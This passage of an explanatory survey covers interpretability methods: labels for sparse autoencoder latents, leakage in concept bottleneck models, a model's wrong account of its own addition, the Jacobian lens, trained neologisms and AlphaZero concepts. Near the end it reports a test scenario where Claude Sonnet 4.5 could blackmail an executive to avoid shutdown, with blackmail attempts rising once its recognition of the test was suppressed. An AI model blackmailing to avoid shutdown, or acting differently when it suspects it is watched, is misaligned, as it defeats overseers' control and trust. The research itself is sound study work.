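which is the number of latents in both sets divided by the number in at least one. It averaged 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. The miss rates also look better from the other side. In layer 53, latents with a content label responded to about 93% of the reworded English sentences and 74% of the Serbian ones in Latin script. Labels that work this often can help someone search a model for relevant latents, although a monitor that must catch every case needs something more reliable. Shi and colleagues likewise conclude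 that these latents are useful for detection and intervention in particular settings, while warning that a latent with a good description may be one the network doesn't use.

It is less clear whether the latents are stable. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, cite a finding that autoencoders trained in the same way on the same data learn different latents when their random starting values differ. Such comparisons depend on whether latents are matched by their directions, the inputs that activate them, or their effects on the output. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two latents can have identical directions but never be active on the same input, or be active on exactly the same inputs but have perpendicular directions. Splitting can also make two autoencoders look more different than they are. If one has a single latent where the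 other has two, each covering half of its activity, the single latent has a similarity of only about 0.71 with either half, even though the halves together match it perfectly. A latent labelled in one autoencoder may therefore have no exact counterpart in another, even when both are trained on the same model.

Newer training methods can reduce absorption. The one that Jin and colleagues propose adds a penalty computed over many inputs at once. For each latent, it squares the weights across a batch of inputs, adds them up and takes the square root. Suppose that a batch contains 100 words beginning with S, of which five are "short". With separate latents, the "starts with S" latent has a weight of 1 on all 100 words and the "short" latent has a weight of 1 on five. With the merged latent, the first is active on only 95 words and the merged one has a weight of $\sqrt{2}$ on five. The two totals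 are

$$\sqrt{100} + \sqrt{5} \approx 12.2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sqrt{95} + \sqrt{10} \approx 12.9$$

so merging is now the more expensive choice. The method applies the penalty to pairs of latents in proportion to how similar their directions are, which spares latents for unrelated concepts. The proof that it discourages absorption holds only under a certain condition, and in trained autoencoders with 65,536 latents, 88.1% of 4,555 absorption pairs met it. Jin and colleagues report less splitting and absorption than with earlier methods, without any loss in how accurately the autoencoder reproduces the activations. If this holds up, it removes one cause of bad labels. Someone still has to name the latents, and the strongest examples mislead in the same way whichever method produced them.

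Labels can also describe what a latent does to the output. The usual labels are based only on which inputs activate a latent, so they can leave out its effect on the output. Judging by its inputs, Chanin's second latent is for the word "short". The researchers had to remove it to learn that the model also relied on it for the word's first letter. A label that mentioned both the word and its first letter would be more accurate than one that mentioned only one of them.

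Researchers can investigate what a latent does by artificially increasing its activity and reading what the model writes, a technique called steering. In one Anthropic demonstration, researchers set a latent labelled "transit infrastructure" to five times its highest normal value and asked the model for the best way to get to a shop down the street. The answer changed from walking to walking across the bridge. This fits the label, but the latent never reaches that value without intervention, and parasite features show that control over the output doesn't prove that a model normally uses a feature in that role. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* repeated such experiments on Llama 3.1 and found that steering worked in basic cases, but the results depended heavily on the layer, the strength of the change and the context. A label based on steering should therefore come with the settings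 that produced it and a check that the effect also appears at strengths the latent reaches on ordinary text.

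## Models built to reason through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model starts with a fixed list of named concepts, whereas neurons and latents are labeled only after a network has learned its features. The current form, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, has two stages. The first takes an input, such as a photograph of a bird, and scores each concept on the list from 0 to 1. The second computes the answer, here the species, from these scores alone. The second stage is often linear, meaning that it multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results, so a person can see how much each concept contributed.

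A person can also correct a score. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested such models with 705 people. In an example from the paper, the first stage fails to detect a bird's striped chest, so the model names the wrong species. When the user changes "striped chest" to "yes", the second stage recalculates and names the right one.

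An ordinary network can encode a concept without using it, so researchers have to test whether it does. In a concept bottleneck model, the second stage computes its answer from the concept scores alone, so an explanation based on those scores describes part of the computation. If the explanation for a melanoma classification were a high score for irregular streaks, that score would have produced the answer. But a doctor would learn something about streaks only if the score measures streaks, and the name attached to a score doesn't limit what information it carries.

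### How a score can carry more than its name

Suppose a model must distinguish eight equally common bird species using only two yes-or-no concepts, "black wings" and "striped chest". These have four possible combinations. If two species share each combination, the second stage can only guess between the two, so its accuracy is at most 50%.

Scores remove this limit. Species A and B both have black wings and striped chests, but the first stage could score "black wings" at 0.9 for A and 0.6 for B. A person reads both scores as "yes", and both count as correct, yet the second stage can still use the difference to tell A from B. If the first stage separates the other pairs the same way, with scores of 0.1 and 0.4 for species without black wings, the model can identify every bird. Even a linear second stage can do this, by choosing the species whose usual scores are closest to the bird's.

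Researchers call this leakage. The explanation for "A" would list black wings and a striped chest, which B also has, while the real difference might be the shape of the bill. Correcting a score can then make the model's answer wrong. If a user confirms that B has black wings by changing its score from 0.6 to 1, the score moves closer to A's, and the model replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

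*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example. A model recommends cancer treatment using concepts that doctors assess in a local tissue sample, such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which these concepts don't cover. The model may learn to encode signs of spread in the grade score, so a doctor who corrects the grade would unknowingly change that information too.

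Training can reward leakage. In joint training, one of three methods that Koh and colleagues described, both stages learn together by reducing

$$\lambda L_c + L_y$$

where $L_c$ measures the errors in the concept scores, $L_y$ measures the errors in the answers, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count. With a common measure of error, a concept that is present and gets a score of $s$ contributes $-\ln s$ to $L_c$. Lowering B's score from 0.9 to 0.6 raises this from 0.11 to 0.51, an average increase of 0.20 over A and B. Being able to tell the two species apart can lower $L_y$ by $\ln 2$, or 0.69. Leakage therefore pays if $\lambda$ is below about 3.4. A higher $\lambda$ makes this gap too expensive, but a smaller one may still be worthwhile. With scores of 0.9 and 0.8, leakage pays until $\lambda$ reaches about 12.

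The other two methods train the stages separately. In sequential training, the first stage learns the concepts, and the second stage then learns from the first stage's scores. In independent training, the second stage learns from the true concept labels instead.

### Early evidence of leakage

Margeloiu and colleagues suggested in 2021 that training the first stage without the answers would reduce leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found that leakage still occurred. They used pictures of handwritten digits, half of them odd and half even, with every 4 and 5 left out, and chose "is a 4" and "is a 5" as the concepts. Neither concept was true of any picture, so the concepts could not help tell odd digits from even ones. Yet after sequential training, the second stage was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for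 guessing.

The scores helped because they reflect how far each picture lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". This distance preserves some of the main differences between the digits, and those differences help separate odd from even. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) found the same problem in artificial data whose concepts had nothing to do with the answer. Accuracy was high with exact scores but fell to nearly 50% when the researchers rounded the scores to yes or no.

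Margeloiu and colleagues also used heatmaps to examine which parts of a picture affect each concept score. According to Espinosa Zarlenga's *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), they showed that a concept score can be accurate even if it doesn't depend only on the relevant part of the picture. The most common test dataset, 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 labelled attributes, may encourage this. In the version Koh and colleagues prepared, all photographs of a species have the same attribute labels. A model's first stage can therefore score "black wings" correctly by recognising the species from its head, even when the wings are hidden.

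### Measuring leakage

Concept accuracy is a poor test for leakage because it treats 0.6 and 0.9 as the same answer. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that encoded the name of a basketball team in the concept "young", which helped it predict "male".

Parisini and colleagues compared pairs of models with nearly the same accuracy on three artificial datasets. They then replaced all the concept scores with the true values. A second stage trained on the true values gets every answer right in these datasets, so a large loss after this correction is a sign of leakage. Some of the models used unbounded scores instead of scores between 0 and 1. The last column follows from the losses that the paper reports:

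| Dataset | Scores | $\lambda$ | Concept accuracy | Answer accuracy | Answer accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | 0 to 1 | 5 | 99.3% | 99.0% | 100% |
| TabularToy | Unbounded | 5 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 70% |
| dSprites | Unbounded | 5 | 99.3% | 96.5% | 100% |
| dSprites | Unbounded | 0.5 | 99.2% | 96.5% | 86% |
| 3dshapes | 0 to 1 | 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3dshapes | 0 to 1 | 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 33% |

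Both 3dshapes models looked perfect before the correction. The one trained with less emphasis on concepts lost two thirds of its accuracy when it received the true values.

This test can also miss leakage. It would detect none in the bird example, because accuracy after correction is 50%, the most that a second stage trained on true values could achieve with those two concepts.

Parisini and colleagues instead measure how much more a score reveals about the answer than the true concept does. Let $I$ be mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and let $H(y)$ be the total uncertainty about the answer $y$. For a concept with true value $c_i$ and score $\hat{c}_i$, the leakage about the answer is

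$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat{c}_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

Identifying one of eight equally likely species takes three bits of information. Knowing whether the wings are black provides one bit, but the four possible scores for "black wings" provide two. The extra bit is one of the three needed, so the leakage for this concept is 1/3. It is 0 for "striped chest", and the average is about 0.17. A similar measure covers how much information the scores provide about one another.

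The measure was close to zero for models with yes-or-no scores and independent training. In other models it correlated with the loss after correction, with coefficients from 0.49 for skin lesions to 0.84 for one version of 3dshapes. But a low value doesn't prove that a score matches its name. If a "black wings" score measured leg colour instead, and leg colour was equally informative about the species, the measure would be 0. Concept accuracy would reveal this mistake, so interpreting the scores requires both measures.

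*Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied the same measure to four designs in a single training run. Leakage about the answer was 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck model and about 0.1 for two designs with richer representations of each concept. The fourth scored 0.002, but it predicts the answer directly from the image, so its concept scores don't have to carry extra information. The estimates also depend on how they are calculated. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) proposes a related measure and finds that its stability depends on the classifier used to compute it.

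### What it takes for a score to match its name

In *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) define when a name fits one of a model's scores. They imagine a person turning knobs that each change one property of the world, such as the size of an object, and watching the model's scores. If the person can work out which score changes with which knob, the score can take the name of the property that knob controls.

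Write $G_1, \dots, G_n$ for the properties and $M_j$ for a score. The score is aligned if it has the form

$$M_j = \mu_j\big(G_{\pi(j)},\, N_j\big)$$

where $\pi(j)$ picks out one property, $N_j$ is independent noise, and $\mu_j$ is a function that turns them into a score. The definition has two conditions:

- As long as the named property stays fixed, forcing the other properties to change doesn't affect the score.
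- When the named property increases, the average score always moves in the same direction.

The leaky "black wings" score meets the second condition, because every black-winged bird scores higher than every other bird. It fails the first, because changing the bill while keeping the wings black can move the score from 0.9 to 0.6. The second condition rules out scores that depend on the right property in a confusing way, such as a "size" score that is high for small and large objects but low for medium ones.

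Marconato and colleagues prove that aligned scores have no leakage, which they define as how much the scores help predict an answer that depends only on properties they aren't named for. They also argue the reverse, that scores without leakage contain no information about those other properties, but this doesn't follow. Suppose a "shape" score also records an object's horizontal position, while the answer depends only on its vertical position, which is unrelated to both. The score doesn't help predict the answer, so leakage is zero even though the score isn't aligned. Leakage is always measured relative to one task, so a score with no leakage on that task may still have the wrong name.

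#### Concepts that cause one another

Some concepts are causally linked in the world. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a piece of metal whose temperature affects its colour. Turning the temperature knob also changes the colour score, but this doesn't violate the first condition. The score changes because the colour does, and it would stay the same if someone heated the metal while keeping its colour fixed. The definition can therefore distinguish a causal link in the world from a score that mixes two concepts.

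The temperature score is a harder case. A model that sees only a photograph may have to judge the temperature from the colour. If someone paints a cold bar orange, the score rises although the temperature hasn't changed, so it fails the first condition. A person looking at the photograph could make the same mistake. The definition also allows the score to be compared with the person's own concept instead of the actual property, so the score may be aligned with "looks hot" but not with "is hot". The same problem arises in medicine whenever a model has to infer a concept from its visible effects.

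Correcting one score can also give the second stage a combination that never occurs, because a standard concept bottleneck model leaves the other scores unchanged. If a user changes the temperature score from cold to hot, for example, the colour score stays as it was. Marconato and colleagues therefore consider a stricter requirement, that the links between scores should match the links between the person's concepts. In the bird data, Espinosa Zarlenga handles a simple case by hand, correcting mutually exclusive attributes together, such as all the possible wing colours.

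Marconato and colleagues accept imperfect alignment in practice. A model that judges whether apples are ripe needs a colour score that works for red, but not necessarily for blue. They also accept small differences in meaning.

### Remedies and their costs

A higher $\lambda$ reduces leakage, as the calculation with A and B suggests, but Parisini and colleagues found that leakage leveled off above zero. When they raised $\lambda$ too far, some models learned the task badly. On TabularToy, with $\lambda$ at 10, 20 or 50, only three of five training runs reached 90% accuracy.

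#### Yes-or-no scores

The most direct remedy for leakage is to round the scores to yes or no and train the second stage on the true labels. Parisini and colleagues consider such models leakage-free by definition, because no exact values remain to carry extra information. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes rounding as an ad hoc limit on what the second stage receives.

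Rounding alone may not be enough. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts can capture a surprising amount about a set of pictures, since just twenty of them have more than a million combinations. The first stage's mistakes can also help identify the species, for instance if it wrongly reports black wings mostly for one species. Independent training helps with this because the second stage never sees those mistakes during training, so it can't learn to use them.

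How much accuracy these models lose depends on whether the list of concepts is complete. Parisini and colleagues trained second stages on the true values of full and shortened lists. For the birds, accuracy fell from 100% with all 112 attributes to 83.6% with 22. For skin lesions, it fell from 99.9% with 18 signs to 84.0% with ten. Real models do worse because their first stage makes mistakes. When the researchers allowed exact scores instead, the shortened lists led to more leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. They conclude that a task isn't suitable for this kind of model if no further concepts are available.

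#### Unnamed channels

Espinosa Zarlenga draws the opposite conclusion, arguing that incomplete concept lists are normal in practice, so a model without leakage will often be too inaccurate to use. He considers leakage benign if it supplies what the listed concepts lack and stays separate from the part of the model that a correction changes.

He tested this on the birds with 22 attributes. One model had only named scores and used independent training. The other also had 500 unnamed units, which could pass any information to the second stage. Its training added a penalty for wrong answers the model gave when all the named scores were replaced with their true values.

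| Model | Concept score (AUC) | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Named scores only | 93.9% | 47.6% |
| Named scores and 500 unnamed units | 93.7% | 73.3% |

The second model also responded well to corrections. For a given species, an average of 4.3 of its five largest weights matched the first model's five largest. Two versions of the first model with different random starting values shared about 4.5. Without the extra penalty, the overlap was 2.0.

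These results show that unnamed units don't necessarily make the named scores less accurate, but not that the named scores explain most answers. The second model was right and the first was wrong on at least a quarter of the photographs, and much of this gain probably came from the unnamed units. Comparing only the five largest weights can hide their contribution, because 500 small weights may add up to more than five large ones.

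Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a less accurate model without leakage explains no more. This is reasonable if users know that the explanation is partial. He also accepts that leakage may make shortcuts easier to learn, but considers them a general problem of neural networks. But a concept bottleneck was supposed to let only named concepts influence the answer. With unnamed units, the ruler in a photograph of a lesion could influence the diagnosis without affecting any score the doctor sees.

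Units with no assigned concept don't reliably learn a concept that the labels leave out. Mahinpei and colleagues built a dataset with three independent concepts, labelled only two of them, and gave the model one extra unit for the third. The unit didn't consistently represent the third concept, and it sometimes carried information about the other two.

Concept embedding models instead represent each concept with a vector, which has more room for extra information. On the bird images, their accuracy stays almost the same when researchers remove up to 90% of the concepts. Parisini and colleagues take this as evidence that the accuracy depends heavily on leakage. Training these models with greater emphasis on the concepts made each vector carry more information about the other concepts.

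#### Correction by users

Defenders of leaky models rely heavily on whether corrections improve the answers, but Espinosa Zarlenga's own results suggest a limit to this test. During part of an ordinary network's training, he set 22 units to the true values of the 22 attributes, but he never trained the units to predict them. The network still learned to respond to corrections, although the units' own values predicted the attributes with an AUC of only 80.8%. A good response to corrections therefore shows that a network can use true values supplied by a person, but it is weaker evidence that the network's own scores have the same meaning.

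Corrections can also help for the wrong reason. For each concept, an embedding model produces one vector for "yes" and another for "no", and a correction selects between them. Training with corrections rewards the model for putting more information about the answer into whichever vector matches the truth. Correcting "striped chest" may improve the answer partly because the selected vector contains better clues to the species. Parisini and colleagues found this effect in the bird data and in TabularToy, but not in their other three datasets.

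Users can only correct errors they notice, and leakage may not look like an error. In the example with eight species, a score of 0.6 for "black wings" counts as a correct "yes", so a user who checks it against the photograph has no reason to change it.

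## Models' descriptions of themselves, and new words for machine concepts

Someone who wants to know how a language model reached an answer can ask it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic compared a model's explanation with the computation it was supposed to describe. They asked the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it had done this, it wrote that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens.

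The researchers also traced the computation with a relative of the sparse autoencoder, following how latents in one layer activated latents in later layers. They found two paths running in parallel:

- One path dealt with approximate size. It combined a number near 36 with a number near 60 and arrived at a sum near 92.
- The other dealt with last digits. It combined a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 and arrived at a sum ending in 5.

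The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The model's account was partly right, since the model does combine the 6 and the 9. But in the trace, the tens digit came from the rough estimate rather than from adding 3, 5 and a carried 1. Such traces miss some of the computation, so they can't fully rule out a carry.

An intervention supports the part about last digits. The latent for "6 plus 9" was also active when the model predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which amounts to adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced this latent with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is a better test than another sum would be, because a citation contains no explicit addition problem.

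Training on human text makes a language model's account of its own method likely to differ from the method it uses. The model learns to explain addition by predicting what people write, and people who explain addition describe carrying. It learns to add because correct answers reduce its error, whatever internal procedure produces them. Training doesn't require the explanation to match that procedure. The model's position is similar to that of Jacovi and Goldberg's text generator, which learned from human explanations to comment on another model's decisions. Anthropic compares the limits of asking a model about itself to people's incomplete knowledge of how their own brains work.

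Other models also seem to add in ways that textbooks don't teach. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix and add them much as people add hours on a clock. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, describes a model that adds using several circles at once. For 6 + 8, a circle with ten positions gives 4, the last digit of 14, and the positions on the other circles help identify the full number. The Anthropic researchers' path for last digits could be another description of a ten-position circle. Part of Goodfire's evidence comes from enlarging the circles to many times their natural size, so that part is weaker evidence about what the model normally does.

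Models can also give convincing but wrong explanations of things outside themselves. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, tested language models on compiler optimisation, which aims to make programs run better. The models' actions succeeded 31 percentage points more often than their explanations matched the measured effects. When the models tuned the settings of a machine-learning system, their explanations did better than their actions by 30 points. The explanations were coherent in both tasks, so coherence did not show which were right.

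### Reading words from activations

Researchers can try to translate a model's activations into words instead of asking the model to describe itself. One method inserts an activation vector into a prompt and has the model describe it. Another trains a model to answer questions about activations. A natural-language autoencoder turns the vector into a written description and then tries to rebuild the vector from that description. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) write in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that such methods can express more than their own method, but take more computation and are more likely to produce descriptions with no basis in the activations. Rebuilding the vector accurately is not a sufficient check, because a description could carry the right information in a form that people misread, as with leakage in concept bottleneck models.

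Their own method, the Jacobian lens, produces only a ranked list of single words. A language model ends its computation by multiplying its final activations by a matrix $W_U$, which gives a score for every word in its vocabulary. The lens estimates how the activations in an earlier layer $\ell$ tend to affect those scores. To do so, it averages over a thousand samples of text:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

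Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation vector in layer $\ell$ at position $t$ in the text, and $t'$ is the same position or a later one. The derivative measures how a small change at $t$ would change the final activations at $t'$. Averaging removes effects that depend on one particular text, and leaves what the activations generally dispose the model to write. The description of a vector $h_\ell$ is then the list of words with the highest values in

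$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

where $\mathrm{norm}$ rescales the vector and $\mathrm{softmax}$ turns the scores into probabilities. The words therefore come from the activations' effect on the output, whereas the usual labels for latents come from the inputs that activate them.

For example, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, but they used the lens to find it in the middle layers. The lens assigns a direction to each word. When the researchers swapped the activations' values along the directions for "spider" and "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

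#### How much of the processing the words cover

The words cover only a small share of the activations. Gurnee and colleagues approximated each activation vector by a sum of a few word directions, usually no more than 25. These sums never explained more than 10% of the variance beyond what random directions explained. They also computed vectors for particular concepts from prompts that asked the model to talk about those concepts. The part of these vectors that the lens could express accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the variance.

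But a small share of the variance can have a large effect. In one experiment, researchers asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as sports, and then name it. They tried to replace its choice by swapping concept vectors. Swapping only the part that the lens can express put the new item among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest, scaled to the same size, did so in 5%. When they also held the relevant word directions at their original values, the rate fell from 5% to zero. This comparison is better evidence than a successful swap alone, which a parasite feature might also produce.

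The lens is much less informative about routine processing. In one test, the model continued a passage with line breaks at a regular width. It broke its own lines at about the right place, which requires some record of their length, yet the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared, and the model answered 46. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed this answer to 65 but didn't move the line breaks. The model can therefore report a line's length correctly using different activations from the ones it uses to break the line.

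The lens has a similar limit with arithmetic. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, it showed 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers of Claude Opus 4.5. These are the right intermediate results, but a list of single words doesn't show how the model added 4 and 17, and the method of addition is what Claude 3.5 Haiku had described wrongly.

The lens can also reveal something that the model doesn't write. In a fictional scenario where Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". After the researchers removed the directions for these words, the share of responses that called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs.

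Other interpretations are less certain. When researchers told a model not to think about something, the word "damn" appeared in the lens in 82% of trials, compared with 30% before the model was trained as an assistant. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively suggest that the model was registering its failure to suppress the thought, but they acknowledge that the word could be a response to the instruction.

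The lens is biased towards familiar concepts because it can only return words from the model's vocabulary. If a feature has no name, the lens returns the nearest words or nothing useful. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, so outsiders can examine the method, but the lens is limited to the vocabulary of any model it is used on.

### Training a new word

Hewitt and colleagues propose inventing words, or neologisms, for concepts that machines and people don't share. They give two main reasons besides the false confidence that a familiar word can create. A successful neologism is specific enough to be informative but general enough to use often, and people can combine it with other words, as in "a short answer that is *w*", where *w* is the neologism.

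A language model represents each word in its vocabulary as a list of numbers called an embedding. To teach it a new word $w$, the researchers do the following:

1. Add $w$ to the vocabulary with an embedding $E_w$, which can start as a copy of an existing word's.
2. Write prompts $x$ that contain $w$, and pair each with a preferred response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$.
3. Adjust $E_w$ until the model favours the preferred responses. Every other value in the model stays fixed.

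With $L$ as the loss for one example and $\mathcal{D}$ as the collection of examples, training solves

$$\min_{E_w}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[L(x, y_c, y_r)\big]$$

Since nothing else changes, the model behaves exactly as before whenever the prompt doesn't contain $w$.

The first experiment taught Google's Gemma to follow requests for long answers. The prompts included an instruction to "ensure" that the response had 400–600 or 600–1,000 words, but with a new word in place of "ensure". The original model never met these limits on the test questions, but with the new word Gemma met them much more often.

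The second experiment trained a word for variety. For each question, a stronger model wrote a series of different answers, and the new word's training favoured the latest answer over the one before it. In the test, Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9. Uniformly random guessing has a $1 - (8/9)^{10}$, or 69%, chance of finding the number within ten guesses. Without the new word, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so its chance was about 20% even after 100 guesses. The new word raised that chance substantially.

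People use both words to tell the model what they want. To learn something from the model instead, Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma score its own answers and trained a word, *w*, on the difference between its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. Answers requested as "extremely" *w* averaged 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not" *w*. A request for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not" *w* produced a refusal, and refusals were often among Gemma's lowest-scoring answers. The word helped people learn about Gemma's scoring, but they still had to read the answers and describe them in ordinary English.

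This method also has the basic weakness of example sets. If Gemma's preferred answers are both more detailed and more enthusiastic, the examples don't determine which property the word stands for. And because training uses only prompts and responses, the word may not correspond to any single feature inside the model. Hewitt and colleagues say that neologisms don't solve the problem of faithfulness, and they judge a word by whether it communicates something useful.

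### What a model writes about its new word

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven kinds of answer in a small version of Gemma. They asked the model what each word meant, although its training included no definitions. For the word that produced wrong answers, the model described "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers".

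To check such descriptions, the researchers put them into the prompt in place of the new word. They measured how much of the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the training examples this closed. If $s$ is the score with the description, the measure is

$$\frac{s - s_{\text{usual}}}{s_{\text{training}} - s_{\text{usual}}}$$

It can exceed 100% if the effect is stronger than in the training examples. Another model, Gemini, wrote the long descriptions by summarizing Gemma's answers to a questionnaire.

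| Kind of answer | New word | Long description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusing | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The new words worked well except for long answers, and most of the long descriptions had similar effects. But a description can have the right effect without being accurate. The description for wrong answers was an instruction to reply with a random word or string of characters, which would produce wrong answers whatever the new word meant. Gemini may also have summarised the style of Gemma's questionnaire replies instead of their content, which the researchers suspect happened with "like".

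The synonyms are harder to interpret. Asking for a "detailed" answer widened the gap by 6%, even though "detailed" sounds like a good synonym for a word that means "long". Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for the word that meant "one sentence". It sounds wrong, but asking for "a lack answer" reduced the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also reduced the median length in Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym. Asking for a "record" answer had no effect, so an odd request doesn't always shorten the answer.

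Many of the synonyms may partly reflect the existing word that each new word's embedding was copied from before training. The embedding of the word for flattering answers began as a copy of "single", and its synonyms included "unique", "unmatched" and "uncommon". The word for frequent use of "like" also began as "single", and Gemma described it as "solitary", "lone" and "isolated". The word for short answers began as "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact" and "precise". Training the same new word from several starting points would show which synonyms come from the concept.

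In the follow-up, the researchers also trained one new word for short answers, one for answers with more numbers, and one for answers that Gemini rated more probable than a reference answer. The last property is closer to a machine concept. When the prompt used the word for it, 67% of Gemma's answers had the property, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. Examples worked better for short answers, with 92% success against 74% for the new word. New words may therefore be most useful for properties that people can measure but can't easily demonstrate.

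### Objections to new words

New words may be needed only temporarily if larger models come to share human concepts. Hewitt and colleagues expect superhuman systems to diverge from people instead, and they think adversarial examples will probably persist. Neither prediction has direct evidence behind it, but people who use today's models already need explanations.

A stronger objection is that existing words are enough, since people can describe an unfamiliar concept with a longer phrase. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may always be possible, but consider it impractical. Without the word "house", people would have to repeat its definition every time, and they couldn't easily form words such as "houseboat". This is a good reason to name a concept that people already understand, but a name alone can't make them understand a new one. In the follow-up, long descriptions in ordinary English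 did almost as well as the new words on average, though most of the concepts tested were already human ones.

Others argue that a complete map of a model's low-level circuits would make new words unnecessary. Hewitt and colleagues reply that such maps will be hard to produce for large models and may not bring understanding. Biologists have mapped all the neural connections of the worm *C. elegans*, but the map was not enough to explain how its nervous system works. It is also unclear which level of detail is right, since a description of every atom in a computer chip would not help people understand the chip. These are good reasons to want some abstraction, but not to stop studying circuits. In the addition case, researchers needed a detailed trace to discover that the model's explanation was wrong, and they could describe what they found in familiar terms such as "near 92" and "ends in 5".

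### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts comes from chess. Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's activations for directions that distinguished between the lines of play it chose and inferior ones, so nobody had to name a concept first. They then filtered for concepts that were teachable, meaning another AI player could learn them from examples, and new, meaning they contained information missing from human games.

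They used chess positions to teach the remaining concepts to four grandmasters, who got better at solving such positions. All four had won a world championship in open classical, open blitz or women's classical chess. Hewitt and colleagues give two reasons for this choice: people learn best what is just beyond their current understanding, and champions are closest to AlphaZero's strategies. They conclude that the concepts were alien but learnable.

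Four people are too few to say how reliably the teaching works. If each player were equally likely to improve or get worse by chance, all four would improve one time in sixteen. Practice could raise those odds without the players learning any new concept. Results from world champions also can't show whether ordinary players would benefit.

Choosing AlphaZero's move doesn't prove that a player has AlphaZero's concept, either. A grandmaster might find the same move for a familiar reason, just as a network might identify planes correctly by detecting shiny tubes. New positions where the two reasons lead to different moves would help tell them apart. The filter for teachability also removed concepts that another AI player couldn't learn, so the study can't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people can't learn. And the players learned from positions without needing a new word for each concept,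 so the result supports teaching machine concepts more directly than it supports inventing words for them.

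## What people come to believe from concept explanations

The grandmasters had to work out AlphaZero's concepts from positions. An explanation in familiar words saves people this effort, but they also assume everything the words normally imply. A dermatologist who reads that a network relied on "irregular streaks" will probably expect it to be less certain when the streaks are blurred, to work equally well with another clinic's camera, and to ignore dark corners. None of these expectations follows from the explanation, and all three may be wrong if the network actually depends on the dark corners. People can infer too much even from an accurate name, as a physicist might when told that a network relies on "mass".

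A misleading explanation can contribute to three errors:

- Someone accepts a wrong answer because the reasons sound right.
- Someone rejects a right answer because the reasons sound wrong.
- Someone has a false picture of how the model works, which may do no harm until conditions change.

Many studies measure how often people agree with a model, which doesn't separate accepting wrong answers from rejecting right ones. Let $p$ be the share of the model's answers that are right, $a$ the share of right answers that people accept, and $b$ the share of wrong answers that they accept. The rate at which they agree with the model is

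$$p\,a + (1 - p)\,b$$

Suppose the model's accuracy, $p$, is 0.7. Someone who accepts every right answer and no wrong ones agrees with the model 70% of the time. So does someone who accepts 70% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones. An agreement rate that matches the model's accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a person can tell right answers from wrong ones.

### What people think a model uses

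To test whether people misunderstand a model, researchers need to know what it uses, so they often plant a signal for it to use. Adebayo and colleagues planted tags and stripes, and only people who knew that such signals might be present rejected the network after seeing its TCAV scores.

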